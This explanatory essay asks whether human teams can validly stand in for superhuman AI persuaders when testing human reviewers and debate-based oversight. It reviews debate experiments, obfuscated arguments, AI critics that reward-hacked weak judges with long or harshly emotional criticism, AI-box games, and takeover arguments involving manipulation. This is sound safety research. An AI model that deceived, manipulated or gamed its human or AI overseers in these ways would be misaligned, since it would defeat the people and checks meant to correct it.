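# Can human teams validly stand in for superhuman persuaders in AI evaluations?

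## What a human stand-in is meant to show

Many plans for keeping advanced AI systems safe depend on people who check what the systems do and can say no. A system that could talk those people into a wrong decision would defeat the plan, so researchers want to know how easy they are to persuade. The AI that worries researchers may not exist yet, so they sometimes use a human stand-in, which is a person or team playing the part of a stronger AI adversary in a test.

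Irving and Askell (2019) made an early case for human stand-ins in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted to know whether a human judge could tell which of two debating AIs was honest. No AI at the time could hold a serious debate, so they proposed experiments in which people would play the AIs. That reason no longer applies, because current systems argue fluently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that these systems change minds more effectively than skilled humans in text chat. The AI that testers now lack is a future one, more persuasive than any they can run.

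Suppose a company employs a reviewer who approves or refuses what its AI system proposes to do. Five skilled people (say two barristers, a fundraiser, a union negotiator and a retired fraud investigator) spend a day writing to the reviewer, trying to get approval for something the reviewer should refuse, and they fail. What has the company learned about an AI that argues better than any of them?

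The five may have failed because the reviewer is hard to fool, but they may also have been bad at this, disliked lying, or run out of ideas. Or the reviewer may refuse everything, in which case the five could not have succeeded and the company has a different problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats attacks on AI systems as a form of measurement, gives a close parallel in a chatbot that declines every sensitive topic and so scores well on any test that counts only refusals. The remedy there is to mix in harmless requests and see whether they get through, which would also work for the reviewer.

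### The terms

The persuader is the party trying to change someone's mind or decision, and the target is that person. Persuasion can be honest. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by false statements or by misleading true ones. One of the five would be deceiving the reviewer by saying that the head of security has signed off when she hasn't, or by writing that she "raised no objection" when nobody asked her.

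A red team is a group of people whom an organisation asks to attack its own system or procedure, to find the weaknesses before anyone else does. The five are a red team. If the company were worried about human fraudsters, it could apply the result more or less directly, because the attackers in the test would also be human. The five are stand-ins only because the company wants to draw a conclusion about a stronger AI, so it has to argue from what the humans did to what that AI could do. The same step comes up in a control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI itself were working against them.

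Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. If five people spend a day trying to persuade a reviewer and fail, the result almost perfectly supports the conclusion that they did not persuade that reviewer that day, but that conclusion is of little use. The same result barely supports the conclusion that no AI could persuade any of the reviewers, which would be very useful. The interesting claims are broader than the first conclusion and narrower than the second.

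Testers usually have to replace the request as well as the persuader, because a company can hardly ask its reviewer to approve something truly dangerous. The reviewer sees a harmless imitation instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses this problem for studies of how much AI helps people do harm, warns that performance on such a proxy task does not always predict what happens in real decisions. A reviewer who suspects that nothing is at stake may be lazier or more suspicious than usual. The test therefore differs from the real situation in both the persuader and the request, and a better team of persuaders reduces only the first difference.

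### Superhuman in which setting?

A superhuman persuader is a system that changes minds or decisions more effectively than the best humans in the setting considered. The definition specifies a setting because persuasion involves several skills, and a system can be better than the best humans in one setting and worse in another.

AI's lead over human persuaders is best documented in text chats between strangers. People give weight to a friend or a doctor they have known for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. In negotiation, the other side has its own interests and can walk away, and the parties often meet in person, where rapport and standing may matter more than they do on a screen. The Hackenburg study did not include experienced negotiators or salespeople, and the researchers allow that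 such people might do better. In mass influence, the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a mediocre persuader with a huge audience can matter more than a brilliant one who lacks that reach.

The reviewer fits none of these neatly. The exchange may be in text, which suits an AI. But unlike a member of the public chatting about housing policy, the reviewer has a job to do, rules to apply and some reason to expect trickery. The reviewer may also deal with the same AI system every day for months, which starts to resemble a relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues list human auditors among the people whose judgement a misaligned AI might try to sway, but their own experiments did not include any. So a company's claim to have tested against "superhuman persuasion" means little unless the company specifies whether it tested persuasion in one written exchange,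 over a year of working together, or across a thousand reviewers at once.

### Reading a success and reading a failure

If the five had succeeded, a persuader at least as able as they were should succeed too. This argument is fairly strong because the team would have found a route to the wrong decision that the company could examine. For example, if the reviewer had given in to a lot of plausible technical detail presented at the right moment, any system that could do the same would be a threat.

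Even in this direction, the inference holds only if the AI has the same access as the human and is at least as able in the respects that led to the human's success. Suppose the retired investigator won by telephoning the reviewer, an old colleague, and calling in a favour. An AI confined to a text box could not have done that, however clever its arguments. The success would still be worth knowing about, but as evidence of how reviewers respond to old colleagues.

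Now take the failure that actually happened. Safety follows only if the AI is no stronger than the team in the abilities that matter. This is a much harder condition to check. After a success, the testers need to compare the AI with the team along one route, which they have watched someone take. After a failure they need to rule out every route, including ones that none of the five thought of. And if the AI is superhuman in that setting, the condition is false more or less by definition, since the whole worry was that it would be stronger. (One failed day is also thin evidence statistically, even about persuaders no better than the five.)

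Irving and Askell described a similar asymmetry for their all-human debates. They expected the problem to get harder as AI systems became more capable, so a scheme's failure against people is easier to believe than its success. They worried mainly that experiments would make a scheme appear to work when it did not.

They also saw how human weakness could produce that error. In one of their prototype games, two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One player describes it honestly and the other lies, and each may show the judge a single pixel at the end. In informal play the honest player won most of the time. But the judge could spoil the game by asking both players to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details of the picture as they could. The honest player can describe what is there, while a human liar has to invent consistent details on the spot and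 may stumble. This method relies on people being slow to invent details, so it might not catch a machine.

The reviewer may have held firm for the same reason. If the five failed because their replies took twenty minutes, or because the fundraiser contradicted something a barrister had written that morning, the company has measured limits that an AI might not share. If they failed because the reviewer checked every claim against a record that no persuader could alter, the result applies much better to an AI, because that defence does not depend on who the persuader is. The reason for a failure is therefore more informative than the failure itself, and a test that records only "approved" or "refused" leaves it out.

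### Why testers use teams

If people are weaker than the AI, an obvious response is to use more of them, in the hope that a group can approximate a mind better than any of its members'. *Intergroup Negotiations* (Polzer, 1996) gives the standard reasons for using teams in bargaining. More people produce more ideas, bring more perspectives, and can take on different roles. In the reviewer's case, one person might draft while a second checks the technical facts and a third only keeps the story consistent. Polzer also notes a drawback, that teams may be more competitive and show less trust and cooperation towards the other side.

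Teams do not always outperform individuals, so this hope needs some checking. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* reports that groups of four who talk their ideas through together produce only about half as many as four people working alone, partly because members have to wait their turn and worry about how the others will judge them. Exchanging ideas in writing avoids some of these problems. In bargaining, *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) did not find that teams achieved the expected better outcomes against lone opponents.

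Another reason for using several people is that a larger group is more likely to include a gifted persuader. If one recruit in ten is gifted, the chance of having at least one is 10% with a single recruit, about 41% with five (one minus 0.9 to the fifth power), and nearly 100% with fifty. But these odds are the same whether the recruits work together or take turns alone.

Researchers compare a real team with a nominal group, the same number of people working alone, whose results are then pooled. As Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) explain in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, this comparison accounts for the extra hours of labour and for the chance that one member could have done as well alone. Any remaining advantage comes from the interaction. A team shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member working alone, and strong synergy if it does better than its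 best member working alone.

Suppose each of the five first works alone on 20 comparable requests, and they win approval for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 of them, an average of 5. Then they work as a team on 20 more and win approval for 8. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, calculate weak synergy by subtracting the average member's score from the team's, and strong synergy by subtracting the best member's. Here weak synergy is 8 − 5 = +3 and strong synergy is 8 − 11 = −3. The team beats its average member, but the company would have had a tougher test if it had sent in the best persuader alone.

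Results like this are common. Meslec and colleagues had 48 small groups of students rank the items most useful for surviving a plane crash in the Canadian winter. On average, the groups scored 0.2 points below their members' average and 5.5 points below their best member. *The Task Space* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with individuals on 20 tasks, using 1,231 people. Groups of three or six beat a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best member in only 26%. Groups showed no strong advantage at writing advertisements, which is probably the task closest to persuasion. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*, Hu argues that groups do well on creative work when everyone can see at once that an answer is right, and fall into disagreement when there is no single best answer. Writing a message to a reviewer is much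 closer to the second kind of task.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) sets a slightly lower bar for strong synergy, requiring only that a team match its best member. It cites older research in which human teams reliably reached that level once they knew who their expert was. This is mildly encouraging for a tester, since a team that recognises its best persuader can at least defer to that person. But the research concerned problems with demonstrably correct answers, and five persuaders might not agree on which of them is the most convincing. The tester can find out by trying each of them alone first. Even strong synergy in the stricter sense would show only that the team is better than its best human member, and the company wanted to know about something better than any human.

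Researchers disagree about the value of human stand-ins. Some consider them informative because skilled people can expose real weaknesses before a stronger AI is available. Others think they understate the threat, since a superhuman persuader could have abilities that no human team can match. Others would test directly against AI persuaders instead. Some doubt the premise, arguing that AI's lead over people in the laboratory is still too narrow to count as superhuman persuasion.

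## The case that human stand-ins are informative

People who defend human stand-ins usually grant that a person is a poor copy of an advanced AI. Their case rests more on the fact that the reviewer in the test is human, as the reviewer facing the real AI will be if the company puts the safeguard into use. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell made this argument about a safety scheme called debate, and most of the experiments that followed also used debate.

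### Two debaters and a judge

Suppose someone asks an AI a question they can't answer, and they can't check the reply either. The AI could mislead them at little risk. In debate, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's reasoning, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers train both systems to win, much as they would train them to play Go. In Irving and Askell's example, someone is choosing a holiday, and one AI recommends Alaska while the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge can follow this exchange without already knowing anything about passport offices.

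The hope is that a system trained to win debates will learn to be honest, because a debater who lies faces an opponent who knows just as much and gains by exposing the lie. Whether that happens depends on the judge. A judge who gives up a prejudice once someone points it out could reach better answers with debaters than alone, but one who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate might improve people's judgement above some threshold of judging ability and worsen it below, but they did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

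"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposes all-human debates in which one person tells the truth and another lies about a question whose answer the experimenters already know. The aim is to learn, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" If honest debaters beat liars picked at random, that shows only that random people lie badly, and a practised liar might still win. So the experimenters have to train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the ones who win most before the score means much.

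### Why results about people might carry over

Irving and Askell expected the methods for training AI to change, perhaps so much that nobody would use debate. They still thought the experiments worthwhile, because any replacement would probably also ask people for judgements: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." If reviewers tend to give in to a mass of technical detail, a company will want to know about that weakness whatever system it later builds. It can respond by training its reviewers, choosing better ones, or keeping certain kinds of decision away from them.

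They also thought a negative result would be useful. If a scheme fails when people play the AIs, researchers have time to switch to another, and governments have time to slow down dangerous development.

Their third reason is that an experiment can show which of two procedures works better, and Irving and Askell thought that this ranking was more likely than either procedure's accuracy figure to hold once the debaters are much cleverer. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of bad requests when they consult the records and 20% when they rely on memory. Against a better persuader, the rates might rise to 30% and 60%. The 5% figure would then be useless as a forecast, but the company would still have been right to make its reviewers consult the records.

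The ranking of procedures can change when an AI replaces the human team. Asking for details at speed, for example, could work best against human liars and worst against an AI. A tester therefore needs some idea of why one procedure beat the other before trusting the ranking.

### What could go wrong

Irving and Askell set out the problems with their own proposal at some length. People may lie badly, either because they dislike lying or because they have had little practice, while an AI trained to win might lie without difficulty whenever lying paid. Experts are an awkward case. A physicist who can argue about a hard question has spent years trying to say true things about physics, and may be hopeless at building a consistent false account. (Whether people lie better in groups is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

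Besides being slow, human liars have other tells that an AI might lack, such as their tone of voice and eye contact. Showing judges only the finished transcript is one remedy, but it caused a problem when Irving and Askell tried it in an informal debate about theoretical computer science. The layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar. Because the two had so little contact, the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge, including several who only read the transcript later, identified the honest debater. Two debates prove nothing, as Irving and Askell say, but these show that a precaution against tells can also handicap the honest side.

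There may also be a better lie that none of the debaters has thought of. Practice and selection reduce this risk, but experimenters can't know whether the debaters have found the best lie. Experimenters also need questions with known answers to score the judge, but the scheme is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

The last worry is whether results from human debaters carry over to very different AI debaters. Irving and Askell regarded this as fundamental, since nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet.

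Most of these worries are that the human liars are too weak, which would mainly cast doubt on results where the honest side wins. But in the first serious experiments, the honest side often lost.

### The experiments at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a group at OpenAI tested the proposal. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe their expert debaters as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". The debaters argued over short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The group wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a narrow win over some weaker method would not have shown.

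Free-text debates did not work reliably, even with very clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions and steered discussion away from the weak parts of their case. After each kind of failure, the group changed the rules and tried again.

One of the changes used a teammate to imitate copying, which is possible with an AI but not with a person. A computer can copy an AI at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can then question the copy separately to see whether the answers agree. In the human version, the group brought in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement, and the teammate answered in place of a copy. The teammate was there for this purpose, not to make the side cleverer.

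The new rules fixed several problems but exposed a worse one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must be wrong, but the honest debater cannot say which.

A judge who can check only a few steps of a long argument will probably miss a single false one. If an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding the false step is 5%. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument. A judge who distrusts all long arguments will reject sound ones too. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments of this kind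 for every physics question they had been studying.

The dishonest debaters won using only written argument, which an AI debater would also have, and they left examples that other people could study. A loss would have been harder to interpret, because they might only have been squeamish, out of practice, or missing one good idea.

The company's reviewer faces the persuader alone, but in debate a more capable AI also improves the honest side, and a cleverer honest debater might find the false step that a human missed. Barnes and Christiano thought this would not be enough. The theoretical result that a judge with limited time could settle enormously complicated questions through debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could find any flaw. Real debaters have limited computing power, and finding a flaw can take far more work than building the argument around it.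 If both sides improve together, the dishonest debater can use harder arguments.

This extrapolation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Barnes and Christiano also had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors. They did establish that a liar can sometimes beat an equally knowledgeable opponent, so debate under the existing rules could not be trusted in general.

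### A reply from theory

Their result still mattered in 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* included the absence of obfuscated arguments among the things developers would have to establish. The main attempt to meet that requirement is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which proposes different rules for debate.

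Under these rules one debater, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims. The other, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true and no longer has to point to the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose Alice makes 200 claims, all of which must hold, and Bob gives each a 99.5% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so Bob has cast serious doubt on the conclusion without finding a flaw. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she cannot show that any particular probability is wrong.

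The drawback is that Bob can defeat long, fragile honest arguments in the same way. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. For example, a programmer might run many overlapping tests of the same code, so that doubt about any one test matters little. If every argument available to Alice is unstable, she loses even though she is right.

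Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob, with computing effort comparable to a dishonest Alice's, can win against her on average whether or not her argument is stable. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

Barnes praised the technical work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that announced the method, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such schemes. There is little experimental evidence so far. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI systems under the new rules and found that they did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame the training process itself, but their debaters were tiny by current standards,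 so the failure is weak evidence about capable ones.

Defenders of stand-ins can cite this history in their favor. A few people arguing about icebergs found a fault in a safety scheme before any AI could have revealed it, and theorists then had years to work on a repair.

### A famous success that supports less

The best-known human stand-in is probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2002 he played an AI locked inside a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text, and the gatekeeper only had to keep refusing. Yudkowsky won the first two of these AI-box games. By his own account, he later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

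The games show that a person can talk at least some confident volunteers into a decision they had meant to refuse. They can't show how often this would happen, because there were only five games, all with the same persuader and with gatekeepers who had volunteered for the challenge. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether he used a method that an AI could copy, or whether a better-prepared gatekeeper would have resisted it.

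### Hiring people who argue for sport

Measuring how often liars succeed requires many sessions and a known truth. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, collected 413 sessions at New York University. Each was about a science fiction story, roughly 28,000 characters long, that only the debaters could read. The judge saw a difficult question about the story and two possible answers. Because the story was fiction, general knowledge was almost no help.

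In a debate, one person defended the right answer and another the wrong one. Each could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation from the story. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser had an even chance of arguing for the right or the wrong answer. The adviser could write twice as much as each debater, so the judge could read the same amount in both conditions.

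Several features of the design address Irving and Askell's worries. Twelve of the nineteen participants belonged to the university's debating team, so they were used to defending positions they had not chosen. A leaderboard ranked people on how well they argued for wrong answers, which gave them a reason to lie well. Because liars often took longer to write, the judge saw neither debater's latest message until both had finished writing.

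Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Dishonest advisers working alone fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions.

The weakness of the single adviser is clearer in the judges' scores. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Someone who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score log₂(0.5), which is −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so those with one human adviser did worse on average than if they had said "50%" and stopped immediately. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which skilled liars can cause judges to make.

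Michael and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4, then a leading AI model, in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies, which is essentially the same. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). A tester who had used only the AI available in 2023 might have concluded that a single adviser was as safe as a debate. The students showed that it wasn't, because they could lie more convincingly than the AI could at the time.

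In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. More skill should reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second, so the researchers expected debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as debaters became more capable.

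Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the NYU debates. This is only weak evidence against Barnes and Christiano's finding, because the NYU debaters argued about stories, where a short quotation can often settle a dispute, while a long chain of reasoning about physics offers more places to hide an error. Michael and colleagues also accept that their dishonest debaters may have missed a winning strategy or given up too easily.

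Negative results need the same care. Earlier researchers held human debates over questions from the same collection and found no significant benefit, but anyone who took that result as final would have abandoned debate too soon. The researchers allowed at most one round of rebuttal, and they let the judge skim the story for 90 seconds, which may have taught the judge more than the debaters did.

### What happened when AIs took over the debating

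By 2024 AI systems could argue well enough to test the prediction. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same type of story and question, with AI debaters that wrote sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser. The ten-point gap matches the one between human debaters and human advisers. The researchers then varied how persuasive the AIs were, using another AI as the judge. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive single advisers, as the NYU mistakes had suggested.

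In this setting, the human stand-ins got both the ranking and the trend right. Julian Michael cautions in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in the second part was too easy to exploit, because it believed a single adviser about 90% of the time. He reports that his group later trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

Results are more mixed when there is no hidden text to quote from. In the same talk, Michael says that Google DeepMind tried debate on exam questions with a weaker AI as judge and did not get positive results. Human judges have done better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026),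 Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the questions so that about half the judges would start out with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

These figures bear out Irving and Askell's point about rankings rather well. Debate beat the single adviser each time the judges were human and the AI debaters were reasonably able. The success rate, however, ranged from 88% down to 58%. Someone who had taken the students' 84% as a forecast for scientific controversies would have been badly wrong. (The subject matter and the judges' prior beliefs changed along with the debaters, so this is not a clean test of swapping people for AIs.)

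The ranking is less dependable when an AI is the judge. Carro and colleagues found that the same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single adviser only when the AI judge was above a certain level of ability, much as Irving and Askell had guessed about people. So the argument that the judge stays the same holds only while the judge is a person. A company that replaces its reviewer with a cheaper AI monitor can't assume that its experiments on people still apply.

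Irving and Askell's worry about undiscovered strategies now looks like their most serious one. Khan and colleagues selected among arguments that their AIs already tended to write, whereas training can teach an AI new ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. Debate made the judge harder to exploit than when it saw solutions alone, but only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, from July 2026, describes critics that learned to persuade a weak AI judge by condemning correct solutions in harsh, emotional language.

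A person could have thought of either tactic, and human judges might see through both. But the AIs found them without anyone suggesting them, because the tactics worked on that judge. Hired debaters get far fewer attempts, and they may stop looking once they have an approach that seems good enough.

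## The case that human teams understate the threat

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems went within a year from never winning a Go match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If five good amateurs had attacked a position on the board just before that year and failed, their failure would have shown that the position was safe against amateurs, but almost nothing about how it would fare against the coming programs. People who distrust human stand-ins interpret a failed persuasion test the same way. The company's five persuaders ran out of ideas after a day, but a superhuman persuader might have had better ones.

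### Speed, numbers and quality

A team can copy some advantages of a stronger mind more easily than others. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) distinguishes three forms such a mind could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These definitions concern general ability, so a system could be a superhuman persuader in some setting without meeting any of them.

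A tester can imitate speed by giving the team extra time without letting the reviewer see it. For example, if every message arrives the next morning, the reviewer can't tell whether it took ten seconds or all day to write. This would probably help, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. But extra time can make up for only modest differences in speed. One of Bostrom's imagined minds runs 10,000 times faster than a human brain, so in ten minutes it would do about 1,670 hours of thinking. A team of five would need roughly eight working weeks to match that for a single message.

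Even then, five people thinking for eight weeks are not equivalent to one person thinking for forty. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Much of persuasion is sequential, because what to write next depends on how the reviewer reacted to the last message.

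Numbers help most, Bostrom thinks, when people can split a problem into parts, work on them separately and check each part independently. He mentions building a space shuttle. Some of the persuaders' work is like this, such as checking technical facts or reading through the reviewer's past decisions, and five people will do it better than one. (Bostrom's own picture of a collective superintelligence is a planet with a million times Earth's population, so a team of five, or fifty, is a very small model of it.)

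Quality is the form of superintelligence that a team can't imitate. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He thinks there are probably problems that a superintelligence could solve but no group of ordinary humans could, however large. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could verify separately, and he suggests they may include some strategic thinking. Persuading a careful reviewer over several weeks looks a lot like that kind of problem.

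He also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. Five people with amusia could not write a good tune however long they worked together, and they might not recognise one if they heard it. Perhaps there is some talent for reading people that every human lacks in the same way. A larger team is more likely to include someone with a rare gift, but adding people doesn't help with persuasive moves that are beyond every human.

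This is an argument that there could be persuasive moves no human would think of. Nobody can give an example, since whoever described one would have thought of it. Bostrom accepts that we can't clearly see which problems are out of our reach. Testers therefore can't estimate how much a human team misses for this reason, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a little or nearly everything.

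### What time, money and scripts can buy

Other differences between a team and an AI are easier to assess, and the most important may be practice. A professional who held ten serious conversations every working day for thirty years would have held about 75,000 in total. A chatbot with a million daily users passes that number within a couple of hours, and if its developer trains it on how those conversations went, every copy can benefit. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program periodically pooling their memories, so that each one has whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

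The company can get a modest amount of practice by hiring experienced people and letting them rehearse on substitute reviewers. Scripts help too, because a good fundraising script contains lessons from thousands of calls that its users never made. But a script contains only what someone could put into words. It can include a reminder to mention the deadline early, but it helps much less when the reviewer makes an odd joke and the fundraiser has to decide whether he is annoyed.

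A human team can more easily reproduce an AI's recall of its target. An AI could draw on everything the reviewer has written to it, whereas human working memory, according to Bostrom, holds four or five items at a time. For a single day's exchange, a team member with a searchable transcript can make up most of the difference. After a year of daily messages, searching becomes harder because team members find only what they think to look for. They may not notice, for example, that the reviewer approves more readily in weeks when his manager is away.

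The gap grows when the AI knows about many people at once. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that most persuasion works by finding something that really is in the other person's interest and showing them that it is. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. He gave senators the seats they wanted and gained influence over them in return, though many disliked him. With 203 seats there are about 20,500 possible swaps of two seats and about 2.7 million three-way rotations, of which Johnson can't have considered more than a small fraction.

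A team with a spreadsheet could go through all of them if it knew what every senator wanted. That is hard to learn, but an AI that already worked with everyone in an organisation might know what each person wanted without asking. Such an AI could tell our reviewer that approving this request would free him from a task he hates, because it had found a colleague willing to take the task on. Five outsiders with a day and a text box could not make that offer unless the company first gave them access to the whole organisation. A test that looked only for lies would also miss the problem, since everything the AI told the reviewer would be true.

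Human teams would struggle to match coordinated AI copies at scale. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things, but Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid this problem. Against one reviewer, a well-run human team may come close to a copy clan, because a shared log and an agreed story would stop the fundraiser from contradicting the barrister. Against a thousand reviewers at once, the company would need thousands of persuaders, so it would probably test only a sample.

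With enough money, a human team can avoid fatigue almost completely by working in shifts. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40 of them, so keeping a team of five working around the clock would take about 21 people. Some context will be lost when one shift hands over to the next. Few companies would pay for this, so most tests will not show what happens when the reviewer gets tired and the persuader doesn't.

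Discomfort at lying depends mainly on whom the company hires and how much they rehearse, as with the student debaters at NYU. A script can also spare the person reading it from inventing the lie.

An AI persuader may also have earned people's trust, an advantage that a visiting human team almost entirely lacks. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an adviser whom people have good reason to trust, because it is nearly always right, is more worrying than a salesman. The main question is then whether people notice the one piece of advice that is off. Human stand-ins could earn that kind of trust only by doing useful work beside the reviewer for months before trying to mislead him.

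One commenter on the post asked what catastrophic thing AIs could convince people of that human advisers would not have anyway. The commenter also expected developers to restrict what their AIs say on the biggest questions. This is a fair challenge to the grander scenarios, but it matters less for the reviewer, who could do serious harm by wrongly approving one request.

### Forethought's argument

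So far the argument has assumed that a persuader well beyond the best humans is possible. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes that assumption explicit as one of five steps:

1. AI manipulation and social influence are already well within the human range.
2. They can go significantly beyond peak human levels, and are reasonably likely to do so in the near future.
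3. Superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable ways for AI to take over.
4. Superhuman or even peak-human persuasion could be catastrophic without a takeover, for instance by leading people to believe false things at a critical time.
5. People should therefore do significantly more to reduce and counteract the danger.

Linch uses "peak human" to mean people like Bill Clinton discussing politics in person or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than such people in several important ways. It would not need to hypnotise anyone or find a string of words that takes over the listener's mind.

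The second step matters most for human stand-ins. It claims that influence can pass the human peak, and that it may well do so soon. If the first claim is false, a company could in principle hire people as good as any AI will ever be, and their failure would be strong evidence that an AI would fail too. If only the second is false, human teams are adequate for now but will stop being adequate at some unknown date. The third and fourth steps concern how much harm would follow, so someone could reject both and still think that human teams understate what an AI could do. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

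The best-known argument for the first claim comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a scenario of rapid AI progress. If humans physically couldn't run faster than 15 miles an hour, many good runners would be bunched just below that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt is alone at the far end of a bell curve. This suggests that the record depends on how many people have tried running, and that Bolt is nowhere near a physical limit. Bill Clinton stands out from other politicians in the same way, so it would be a strange coincidence if he were at the limit of charisma.

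The argument is right that population size matters. If charisma followed a normal distribution, the most charismatic of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and the most charismatic of a hundred times as many people would be about 7 above. But the argument is about the persuader's talent, and a tester cares about the effect on the target, which could stop growing long before talent does.

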